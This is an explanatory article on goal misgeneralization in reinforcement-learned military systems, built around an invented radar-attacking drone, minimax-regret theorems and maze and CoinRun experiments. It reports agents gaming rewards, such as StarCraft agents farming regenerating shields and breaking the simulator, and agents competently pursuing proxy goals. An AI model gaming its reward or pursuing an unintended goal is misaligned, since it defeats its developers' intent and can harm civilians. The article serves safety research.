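# Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement-Learned Military Targeting and Autonomy Systems

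## What goal misgeneralization is and where reinforcement learning enters weapons

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mainly in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and an algorithm makes it more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Military researchers use this method to build software that flies fighter aircraft, plays the enemy in wargames and coordinates groups of drones.

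The two main questions for weapons are whether goal misgeneralization does or would occur in military systems, and whether reviews and tests before fielding would catch it. There is little direct public evidence from fielded weapons, so it is important to distinguish goal misgeneralization from other failures that look much the same from outside.

### Reward, policy and goal

In supervised learning, people give a system examples with the right answers attached: this image shows a tank, that one a lorry. Reinforcement learning supplies no right answers. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the process as a loop. At each step the system observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and finds itself in a new situation. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

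G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 1, a drone can gain by turning away from its target to dodge a missile, because the later hit still counts for nearly its full value. When it is 0, only the next reward counts, so the drone gains nothing from the detour.

The policy is the learned rule that turns what the system observes into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Designers write the reward but do not write a goal into the policy, which is whatever rule happened to earn that reward in the situations training presented. Most of those situations are simulated, in large part because, as Bista points out, a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world. A policy trained in simulation learns only from what someone put into the simulator.

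*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses "goal" to describe a system's behaviour. The behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the system as performing the corresponding task well. This definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or want to reach it.

### An invented example: the radar drone

In an invented example, engineers train a drone to destroy air-defence radars. For each emitter in the area, the drone's receiver reports the direction, signal strength and correct radar type. In the simulator, the drone earns a reward of 1 for destroying an air-defence radar and 0 for destroying anything else, which is what the engineers want it to be rewarded for. But they set nearly all the scenes in open country around an air-defence battery, and in 999 scenes out of 1,000 the air-defence radar is also the strongest emitter.

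Two policies can fly a drone equally well but choose different targets. One goes to the air-defence radar and gets an average reward of 1 per scene, while the other goes to the strongest emitter and gets 0.999. Their training scores are so close that the engineers may end up with either. Suppose a force then uses the drone near a city, where the strongest emitter is the airport's civilian surveillance radar. The second policy still flies competently, evading the defences and finding its way through the clutter, but it destroys the airport's radar.

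In this example, the intended goal is to destroy air-defence radars. "Go to the strongest emitter" is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training. The airport is a distinguishing situation, one in which the two goals call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this with two quantities. α is the fraction of training situations that are distinguishing, and β is the larger fraction of situations in use that are. The worrying case is α near 0 and β near 1. For the radar drone, α is 0.001, and over a city with a busy airport, β might be more than half of sorties.

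Part of the invented drone example has a precedent in published research. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) describes a simulated combat drone that had to reach a target point through an air-defence network without being hit. Over 60,000 practice runs, several standard algorithms failed to find the desired route because reward came too rarely to learn from, while the paper's methods produced a policy that got through. The task resembles the flying part of the example but did not include choosing among several possible targets, which is the part that matters most here.

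### Four failures that look alike

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning and first demonstrated it, using video-game environments. It occurs when a policy trained on a reward R earns little of R in conditions unlike training, yet acts capably, as if it were optimizing some other reward R′. The formal definition compares two explanations of the policy's recorded behaviour, that it optimizes some reward and that it optimizes nothing in particular. The policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and the first explanation fits better on average. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, still uses essentially this definition.

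Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Their provisional test of capability is whether a little further training would bring out the right behaviour. Suppose the drone's receiver reported only signal strength. The drone would still strike the airport, which would be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition but not under Shah and colleagues', because no quick retraining could make the drone pick out a difference its sensor does not register. That drone would need a better receiver, whereas the drone as first described needs different training scenes. The stricter definition is more useful for weapons because it separates these two problems, and it is why the invented drone receives correct radar types.

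In a **capability failure**, the system stops acting competently. The drone meets a radar that changes frequency in a pattern the simulator never contained, and it circles until its fuel runs out. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single trained agent. It got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but it skilfully followed a misleading guide when they gave it one, and so earned less reward than if it had done nothing. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that incompetence risks only accidents, while a capable system with a wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad situations. Accidents with explosives are still serious, but a drone that has lost its way is less likely to hit anything than one that competently pursues the wrong target.

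Making a system more capable, the usual remedy, can also make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions. If its measure of success is wrong, better predictions make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, better navigation would help more radar drones reach the airport.

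**Reward misspecification** means that the reward itself is wrong, so maximizing it departs from the intended goal even during training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reports a case from simulated battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which regenerate in one enemy faction. The agents learned to leave those enemies alive, let the shields recover and shoot at them again, because this earned more reward than winning. Anyone watching the training battles could have seen the problem. Watching the radar drone in training would give no such warning, because it behaves as intended in nearly every training scene.

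A **simulator exploit** earns reward through a flaw or boundary of the simulator that the real world does not share. For example, if simulated missiles cannot follow a target along the edge of the map, a drone might learn to approach along that edge. Something similar happened in StarCraft, where Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator itself after the designers closed the shield loophole. Telling an exploit from a clever tactic can require knowledge of the hardware. The simulated combat drone of 2019 learned to fly low through the area where air-defence networks overlapped. Whether that route is a sound tactic or an exploit depends on whether real missiles behave there as the simulated ones did.

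| Failure | Reward in training | Behaviour in training | Behaviour in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Correct | As intended, nearly always | Competent, towards a proxy goal |
| Capability failure | Correct | As intended | Incompetent |
| Reward misspecification | Wrong | Already departs from the intended goal | Competent, with the same departure |
| Simulator exploit | May be correct, but the simulated world is not | Earns reward through the flaw | The trick stops working |

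These categories overlap more than the table shows. Dharna and colleagues treat flawed rewards and flawed environments as two overlapping forms of reward hacking, and call the line between them fuzzy because the reward and environment together specify the task. The line between goal misgeneralization and a badly specified reward can also be unclear. If the engineers had rewarded the drone for destroying any radar, the strike on the airport would be their error in writing the reward. Classifying a real incident therefore requires knowing what the reward was, which weapons developers seldom publish.

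### Where the military uses reinforcement learning

Autonomous systems don't have to use reinforcement learning, since engineers can write autonomous behaviour by hand, as they have long done with autopilots. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that US Air Force officials want 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, but that figure doesn't indicate how many of them will carry a learned policy.

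Reinforcement learning has gone furthest in air-combat manoeuvre. The task suits the method because it is a long sequence of quick decisions, simulators for it exist, and the outcome is easy to score. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems by September 2026, with combat beyond visual range as the next step. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) work on that step in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*. Their agents learn cooperative tactics from reward and copy expert manoeuvres from a small set of demonstrations. Copying an expert is imitation learning, a different method, and systems often combine the two, so it is risky to infer the training method from the result. When DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was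 controlling the flight of a modified F-16 with a pilot aboard, it did not say how the agent had learned.

Wargames and combat simulations use learned agents as opponents or as stand-in commanders. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes an "AI commander" for a battle scenario built in StarCraft II. After 8,000 simulated battles against a rule-based opponent, it did slightly better than a human player and lost fewer of its own troops. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) concluded that learned agents had yet to surpass human or scripted ones in combat simulations for wargaming. The two findings are compatible because the later work attributes the problem to scale, with methods that succeed in small battles often doing poorly in large ones. Its conclusion is also two years old, which is a long time in this field. A wargame opponent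 that has learned the wrong goal kills nobody directly, but it may teach officers to expect behavior that a real enemy would not show.

Planning aids propose or assess courses of action for a human staff. Recent examples are *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a framework for time-critical tactical decisions, and *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026). Both draw on the reinforcement-learning literature, but some planning aids are built on language models. A proxy goal in a planning aid would affect the battlefield only if a person accepted the aid's plan.

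Swarm coordination requires several vehicles to act together, and the number of hand-written rules needed grows quickly. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simplified case in which friendly drones try to stop enemy drones from reaching a restricted area. Each friendly drone decides, among other things, whether to switch its own radar on or off. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a version of the coordination problem in air combat.

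### Target recognition is mostly something else

Object recognition, the function outsiders most associate with military AI, mostly does not use reinforcement learning. Developers train recognizers on labelled examples. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a training set of 3,112 radar images, each labelled as one of eleven target types, including the T-72 tank, a lorry and a bulldozer. If the resulting system mistakes the bulldozer for a tank, that is a classification error rather than goal misgeneralization, because the system was not trained to pursue a reward.

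Such errors are common enough to need no unusual explanation. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles. The best family scored close to 30% average precision, a standard measure on which 100% is perfect, and every model performed poorly on small objects seen from the air. Because these detectors were trained on civilian images, the result doesn't measure how well fielded military recognizers perform, and they conclude that training on military data remains crucial. But the result does show how far performance can drop under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use, even when goals are not involved.

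A recognizer can go wrong for a reason similar to the radar drone's. If all the tanks in its training pictures stand on snow, it may learn to detect snow. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note its likeness to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization includes systems trained without reinforcement learning, so the term could apply to a recognizer. But Langosco and colleagues observe that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning. "Misclassification" fully describes a recognizer's wrong label, because the recognizer has no separate skill, comparable to navigation or evasion, that still works but serves the wrong goal.

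Writing on autonomous weapons often blurs the difference between a wrong goal and a recognition error. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) illustrates goal misgeneralization with a hypothetical surveillance drone that is meant to track enemy movements and starts tracking humanitarian convoys as "suspicious". The scenario fits equally well with a drone that has learned a wrong goal, such as "follow any column of vehicles", and with one whose recognizer mistakes aid lorries for military ones while everything downstream works as designed.

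### One targeting chain, two learned parts

A weapon can contain both kinds of component, and it then matters in practice which one is at fault. In the radar drone, a recognizer trained on labelled signals assigns each emitter a type. This is an established task in electronic warfare; *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (2020) describes systems that classify radars as military or civil, and as surveillance or fire control. The policy then receives these types, along with directions and signal strengths, and chooses where to fly and what to attack.

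The drone could destroy the airport's radar through either of two failures. In the first, the recognizer labels it as an air-defence radar and the policy attacks it. This is misclassification, and a policy with exactly the intended goal would have done the same. In the second, the recognizer correctly labels the radar as civil, but the policy attacks anyway because its choices depend on signal strength and hardly at all on the label. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. The wreckage looks the same in both cases, but a log of the labels that reached the policy would usually show which failure occurred, provided that the drone recorded them and somebody recovered the log.

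The parts can also affect each other during training. Suppose engineers make the simulator more realistic by having the recognizer err in 5% of scenes. A policy that relied on labels alone would now average a reward of about 0.95 per scene, while one that relied on signal strength would still average 0.999. The added realism would strengthen the incentive to learn the proxy goal. This example is invented and is not a finding about any real weapon, but it suggests that testing the recognizer and the policy separately could miss a fault caused by their interaction.

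A wrong goal can do more harm when the policy has more choice. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that chooses which radar to attack fits that definition. If an operator had to designate one particular radar before launch, the drone would count as semi-autonomous, and the policy's preference for strong signals would have much less effect. That preference could still divert the drone towards a stronger source on the way.

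## Theory: why training can leave a wrong goal in place

The radar drone could keep its proxy goal because choosing wrongly in a few rare training scenes barely lowered its average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, can leave a proxy goal in place, and that minimizing worst-case regret instead prevents this. The second result depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in war.

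### Expected value and regret

The theorems concern a collection of scenes, each written θ, and a distribution Λ of how often each one occurs. Training and use draw on the same scenes in different proportions. The expected value of a policy π in a scene, V(π; θ), is its average return there over chance events such as whether a missile hits. Its expected value under a distribution, V(π; Λ), is the average of V(π; θ) over all the scenes, weighted by how often each occurs.

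Regret is the gap between a policy's value in a scene and the best value that any policy π′ could have there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

A drone that scores 0 has a regret of 0 if no air-defence radar was within range, because no policy could have done better. If one was within range and the drone struck the airport instead, its score of 0 gives a regret of 1.

The theorems also depend on an exact definition of "distinguishing". A scene is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A scene is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best achievable intended reward. The radar drone loses the whole reward when it picks the wrong emitter, so C can be any number below 1. As before, α is the share of distinguishing scenes in training and β the share in use.

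### Theorem 1: maximizing average reward

Training never finds a perfect policy, so the theory allows it to stop at any policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. By Theorem 1, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its intended reward there falls short of the best achievable by more than β × C.

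The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every scene. In the distinguishing scenes, choose a version of it that loses more than C. The definition guarantees that one exists.
2. In training, this policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing scenes. In distinguishing scenes it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance, so training may stop there.
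3. In use, it loses more than C in a fraction β of scenes, so its average loss is more than β × C.

The radar drone's proxy policy scores 0.999 in training, which is acceptable with a tolerance of 0.01. If 30% of scenes in deployment have a stronger civilian emitter, the drone attacks the wrong radar in 300 of every 1,000 sorties.

The wrong policy can even get a higher training score than the right one. Suppose a third drone always heads for the air-defence radar but fails at random in 0.5% of its attacks.

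| Policy | Average reward in training | Average reward in use | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar, flawless flying | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Air-defence radar, 0.5% of attacks fail | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Strongest emitter, flawless flying | 0.999 | 0.700 | 1 |

Engineers who had only the last two policies and kept the higher scorer would keep the one that attacks airports.

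Developers could try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by training until the remaining gap is below 0.001, or by adding distinguishing scenes. Adding a few may not be enough. If 2% of training scenes were distinguishing, a policy that always followed the proxy would score 0.98 and fall outside the tolerance, but a policy that chose wrongly in half of those scenes would score 0.99 and pass.

### Theorem 2: minimizing worst-case regret

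The alternative is a decision rule from statistics, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace to Leonard Savage's 1951 work. The rule is to choose the policy whose highest average regret, across all possible mixes of scenes, is smallest. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of that minimum earns an average reward within ε of the best achievable in deployment, whatever mix of scenes it meets.

The proof again takes three steps:

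1. The mix of scenes in use is one of the possible mixes, so a policy's regret in use cannot exceed its worst-case regret.
2. The chosen policy's worst-case regret is at most ε above the smallest achievable.
3. The smallest achievable is 0, because a policy that can observe which scene it is in can do the best thing in each. Regret in use is therefore at most ε.

The result does not depend on α or β. The radar drone's worst-case regret was 1 throughout, a hundred times the tolerance, even when its training score was 0.999, because a single airport scene is enough to produce that regret. The clumsier drone with the intended goal has a worst-case regret of 0.005 and passes.

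Maximizing worst-case *reward* instead of minimizing worst-case regret fails because some scenes are impossible. If a radar is beyond the drone's fuel range, for example, every policy scores 0. Any policy that scores at least 0 everywhere else therefore counts as optimal, so training need not correct the drone at the airport. Regret avoids this problem because it measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable score, so every policy has zero regret in an impossible scene.

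Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove, conversely, that a policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible mix of scenes must approximately minimize worst-case regret. This makes the rule attractive for war, where the enemy influences the mix.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a way to train towards this objective. A second algorithm, here called the scene selector, looks for scenes in which the policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those. If the drone keeps attacking airports, an ideal selector keeps supplying airport scenes until the drone stops.

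### Whether the simulator contains the right scenes

The designers do not have to guess the proxy goal in advance, but they need a simulator that can produce scenes distinguishing it from the intended goal, because Theorem 2 covers only shifts within the collection of scenes available for training. If the simulator does not include civilian radars, for example, no selector can choose the airport scene.

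This assumption is the least likely to hold in war. *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?*, a legal analysis of countermeasures against military AI, lists ways forces already defeat enemy technology: smoke against laser-guided munitions, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras, and jamming against radar and GPS. Such countermeasures are generally lawful ruses, and according to the analysis, similar ones are likely for AI systems. An enemy who discovered the radar drone's preference could place a loud decoy transmitter near every battery and push β close to 1.

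If training brought a policy close to the minimum worst-case regret, an enemy could not defeat it just by using a known kind of decoy more often. But the theorem does not cover kinds of decoy that the simulator cannot produce, and an enemy has a strong incentive to invent one. For cases where all the scenes available before use are non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other methods, such as having the system recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert, but a drone cannot do this while its radio link is jammed.

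### Whether the reward is right in those scenes

Training in a distinguishing scene helps only if the reward there favours the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it does, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. The invented drone's reward is easy to compute because the simulator records which emitter belongs to the airport. The reward would be harder to set if the airport's radar also passed tracks to the air-defence network. Someone would have to weigh the radar's military value against the danger to civilian aircraft and decide whether destroying it earns 1, 0 or a negative reward. If they decide wrongly, training will reinforce the wrong behaviour, a failure called reward misspecification.

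Regret measures performance against the best possible policy. As Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, this does not separate a disappointing result from a harmful one, even when regret is calculated correctly. Under the radar drone's simple reward, flying home without firing and destroying the airport's radar both score 0. Both have a regret of 1 if an air-defence radar was within reach and 0 if there was none, so even a policy with no regret might attack the airport. A penalty for civilian damage would separate the two outcomes. Marklund and colleagues propose measuring harm against the value that would have resulted if nobody had deployed the system.

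### Whether the policy can see which scene it is in

Step 3 of the second proof requires the policy to observe the scene, which is often impossible in war. Suppose jamming makes two emitters look identical to the drone. In one scene the eastern emitter is the air-defence radar, and in another it is the western one. No policy can be right in both. Choosing at random minimises the worst-case regret over all mixes of the two scenes, and that regret is 0.5.

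The smallest achievable worst-case regret is then 0.5 instead of 0. A drone that also chose at random in perfectly clear scenes would have the same worst-case regret as one that chose correctly whenever it could, so the rule gives no reason to choose the better drone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases. The permitted shortfall grows from ε to ε plus the gap between the unavoidable regret in the worst mix and that in actual use. If conditions in actual use are clear, that gap is 0.5 in this example, so the guarantee rules out little.

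The same problem can stall training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once a policy reaches the limit, the selector supplies only scenes where regret cannot fall further, so learning stagnates even though the policy could still improve in other scenes. They refined the objective so that learning continues in those other scenes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar refinement to repair their own guarantee.

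### Whether training gets near the minimum

Theorem 2 describes policies close to the minimum but does not guarantee that training finds one. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier guarantees hold only if the policy and the selector reach an equilibrium, which those methods do not ensure. They proved that their own algorithm converges, but only to a locally optimal policy over a finite set of scenes, and the version they ran does not satisfy all the assumptions of the proof.

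The selector also has to find the high-regret scenes. If the regret on the mix it picks is η below the true worst case, the permitted shortfall in deployment grows from ε to ε + η. If the selector misses airports entirely, η could be close to 1, which would leave no guarantee.

The selector could realistically overlook these scenes. Calculating regret exactly requires the best achievable score in each scene, which Monette and colleagues call generally intractable because it takes an optimal policy for every scene. Practical methods estimate regret instead, commonly by taking the highest return the policy has ever earned in a scene and subtracting what it earns, or is predicted to earn, now. If the drone has attacked the strongest emitter every time, its highest and latest returns beside the airport are both 0. The estimated regret is then 0 although the true regret is 1, so the selector discards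 the scene that would have corrected the drone. Random exploration might produce a lucky hit on the right radar and raise the estimate, but this is less likely the more skill the attack demands.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a related weakness in mazes where only a few random layouts require the agent to fetch a key. Existing estimates failed to pick out these difficult layouts, and the problem grew with the size of the maze. Their improved estimate does better, but it scores any layout the agent has never solved as 0, to avoid training on impossible ones. The same rule would discard the drone's airport scene. A combat simulator is far larger than a maze, so this assumption is also doubtful for military systems. Better algorithms could reduce this problem, but not the problem of unmodelled scenes.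 In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world experiments, regret-based training resisted proxy goals better than ordinary training but did not always reach the minimum.

### Possibility and frequency

Theorem 1 proves that an acceptable policy with the wrong goal exists. It does not give the probability that training will produce that policy instead of one with the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterize what is possible and do not model the learning algorithm's tendencies. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to those tendencies and to chance, such as a neural network's random starting values. The figure of 300 wrong attacks in 1,000 sorties therefore applies only if the drone has learned the proxy goal.

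Which proxies an agent learns depends on more than rarity. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which call for web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for running code. In some runs, they attached an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index label to every factual question. On one set of new mathematics problems, the tag then raised the rate of needless searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. In other runs, they attached tags resembling computer code to every mathematics problem, which caused little needless use of code on factual questions. The imbalance in the training data was the same in both cases. Yang and colleagues link the difference to skill, because the agents had learned to search well but had made little progress in mathematics.

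For a real weapon, α and ε could show that a proxy goal might survive training, but estimating how likely that is takes experiments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* treats the question this way, as one of predicting an agent's behaviour in new conditions from how it was trained.

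## Laboratory experiments on what trained agents pursue

Most experiments on how often agents learn a proxy goal, and which proxy they learn, use video games and mazes, where researchers can control exactly what an agent encounters in training and can train hundreds of agents.

### CoinRun and related games

Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so agents cannot succeed by memorizing them. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

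An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Their agents missed somewhat less often than that, which means the coin had some influence on them. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found almost no influence. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

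When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued it far more reliably in tests. Shah and colleagues got agents to find coins anywhere in a level by spreading the training coins over its last fifth. Agents needed more variety in a maze game where a mouse had to reach cheese in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a gradually larger region around that corner, and the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

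A proxy goal can also be a useful step towards the intended one. In Keys and Chests, another maze game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped agents earn more reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned this proxy partly because they encountered keys more often than reward.

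Shah and colleagues produced a similar result by changing only the length of the game between training and testing. Their agent earned 1 point for each apple it collected and lost 1 point whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing, but a shielded agent destroyed any monster it met. In training, each game lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields usually made sense. In 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Training on 100-step games was enough to fix this. A combat policy trained on short simulated engagements could develop the same fault, for example by continuing to hunt air defences after they no longer mattered to the mission.

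These cases show that goal misgeneralization happens in trained agents, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display it. The agent that followed a misleading guide, however, came from an existing research project. It received its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to change course.

### How much varied training is enough

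Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many distinguishing scenes ordinary training needs. The ordinary method they used was domain randomization, which trains on scenes drawn at random from a fixed mix. They built three maze games, varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and then tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes needed |
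|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect more keys than necessary | About 10% |

Developers therefore cannot take a figure that worked in one task, such as the 2% in CoinRun, and assume it is safe for another. Training for much longer helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

They compared this with several versions of regret-based training. In Cheese in the Corner, every version avoided the proxy goal when only 1% of the underlying mazes were distinguishing. The best version made edited copies of high-regret mazes and calculated regret exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, even 1 in 100,000.

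That success depended on knowing the best possible score, which an algorithm can compute for a small maze but not for a combat simulator. When the method instead had to estimate regret from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely scored well by chance in the distinguishing mazes, and the radar drone's airport scene presents the same difficulty.

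### What agents choose when training leaves the choice open

The researchers in the experiments above mostly knew which proxy goal to look for. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young instead tried to use agents' whole training history to predict what the agents would pursue.

Brown and Young trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −0.1 for every other step. The twelve possible targets combined three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one target each. The researchers then made eight copies of each agent and retrained each copy on a different red or black target, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all.

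For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Many pairs had no right answer, because training an agent on red crosses does not specify whether it should prefer a red ring or a black cross. Not all the tests therefore measure goal misgeneralization, but they show which features of a target an agent has learned to follow, and so which proxy goals it is likely to have.

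The agents could have chosen erratically, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A scores 200 points higher than object B, for example, the agent should reach A first about 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. This average also includes another 190 agents, whose training mazes could contain a second object that earned no reward. The agents' preferences were thus largely consistent, although the reward did not require this.

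On average, shape influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the particular features. An agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things. In a different maze game, Langosco and colleagues had found that colour had more influence. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. These results don't support a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

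Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Its second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so keeping the old preference did not reduce its reward.

When the two targets shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

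### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method called latent policy gradients. It summarizes each agent, whose neural network has 4.8 million adjustable numbers, with ten numbers that determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. The method works as follows:

1. It adds up the values of an object's features to get the object's value, v.
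2. It converts values into choices. The chance of reaching A rather than B or neither is exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1).
3. It simulates each stage of training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers so that the agent becomes more likely to reach the rewarded object. The second stage starts from the numbers the first one produced.
4. It compares the predicted choices with the real ones and tunes 57 settings, which all the agents share. Most of these describe how quickly agents learn each feature and how learning about one feature affects another.

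A simplified version shows why early preferences last. In it, all features start at 0, agents learn them equally quickly, and each stage of training raises the target's value to 1 by adding equal amounts to the values of its colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
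| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond values of 0.5 each. A red cross is therefore worth 0.5 before the agent has seen one, so the second stage adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross. Diamond stays at 0.5 because nothing in the second stage changes it. The agent now values a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1, so it slightly prefers its old target to its current one. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the real agents, including that training order matters mainly when the targets share a feature.

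In 87.71% of cases, the full method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.28%. When the researchers considered only the relative preference between the two objects, excluding runs in which the agent reached neither, the figures fell to 79.03% and 71.69%. Including the earlier stages of training improved the predictions on both measures. Including the order of the stages added little, since a version that ignored it scored 87.10% on the first measure.

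Brown and Young calculated these percentages on the same agents they had used to tune the method, so the percentages could overstate its accuracy. However, its average prediction error rose only slightly, from 0.151 to 0.153, on training histories that were not used for tuning. Random guessing had an error of 0.368. The method also predicted two-stage agents fairly well when it was tuned only on one-stage agents.

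The experiment was limited mainly by using only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so chance may explain some individual results, although the large number of similar training histories partly makes up for this.

### More capable agents and faulty rewards

All of Brown and Young's agents had networks of the same size. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens as agents become more capable, but they used faulty rewards, so their results concern reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization.

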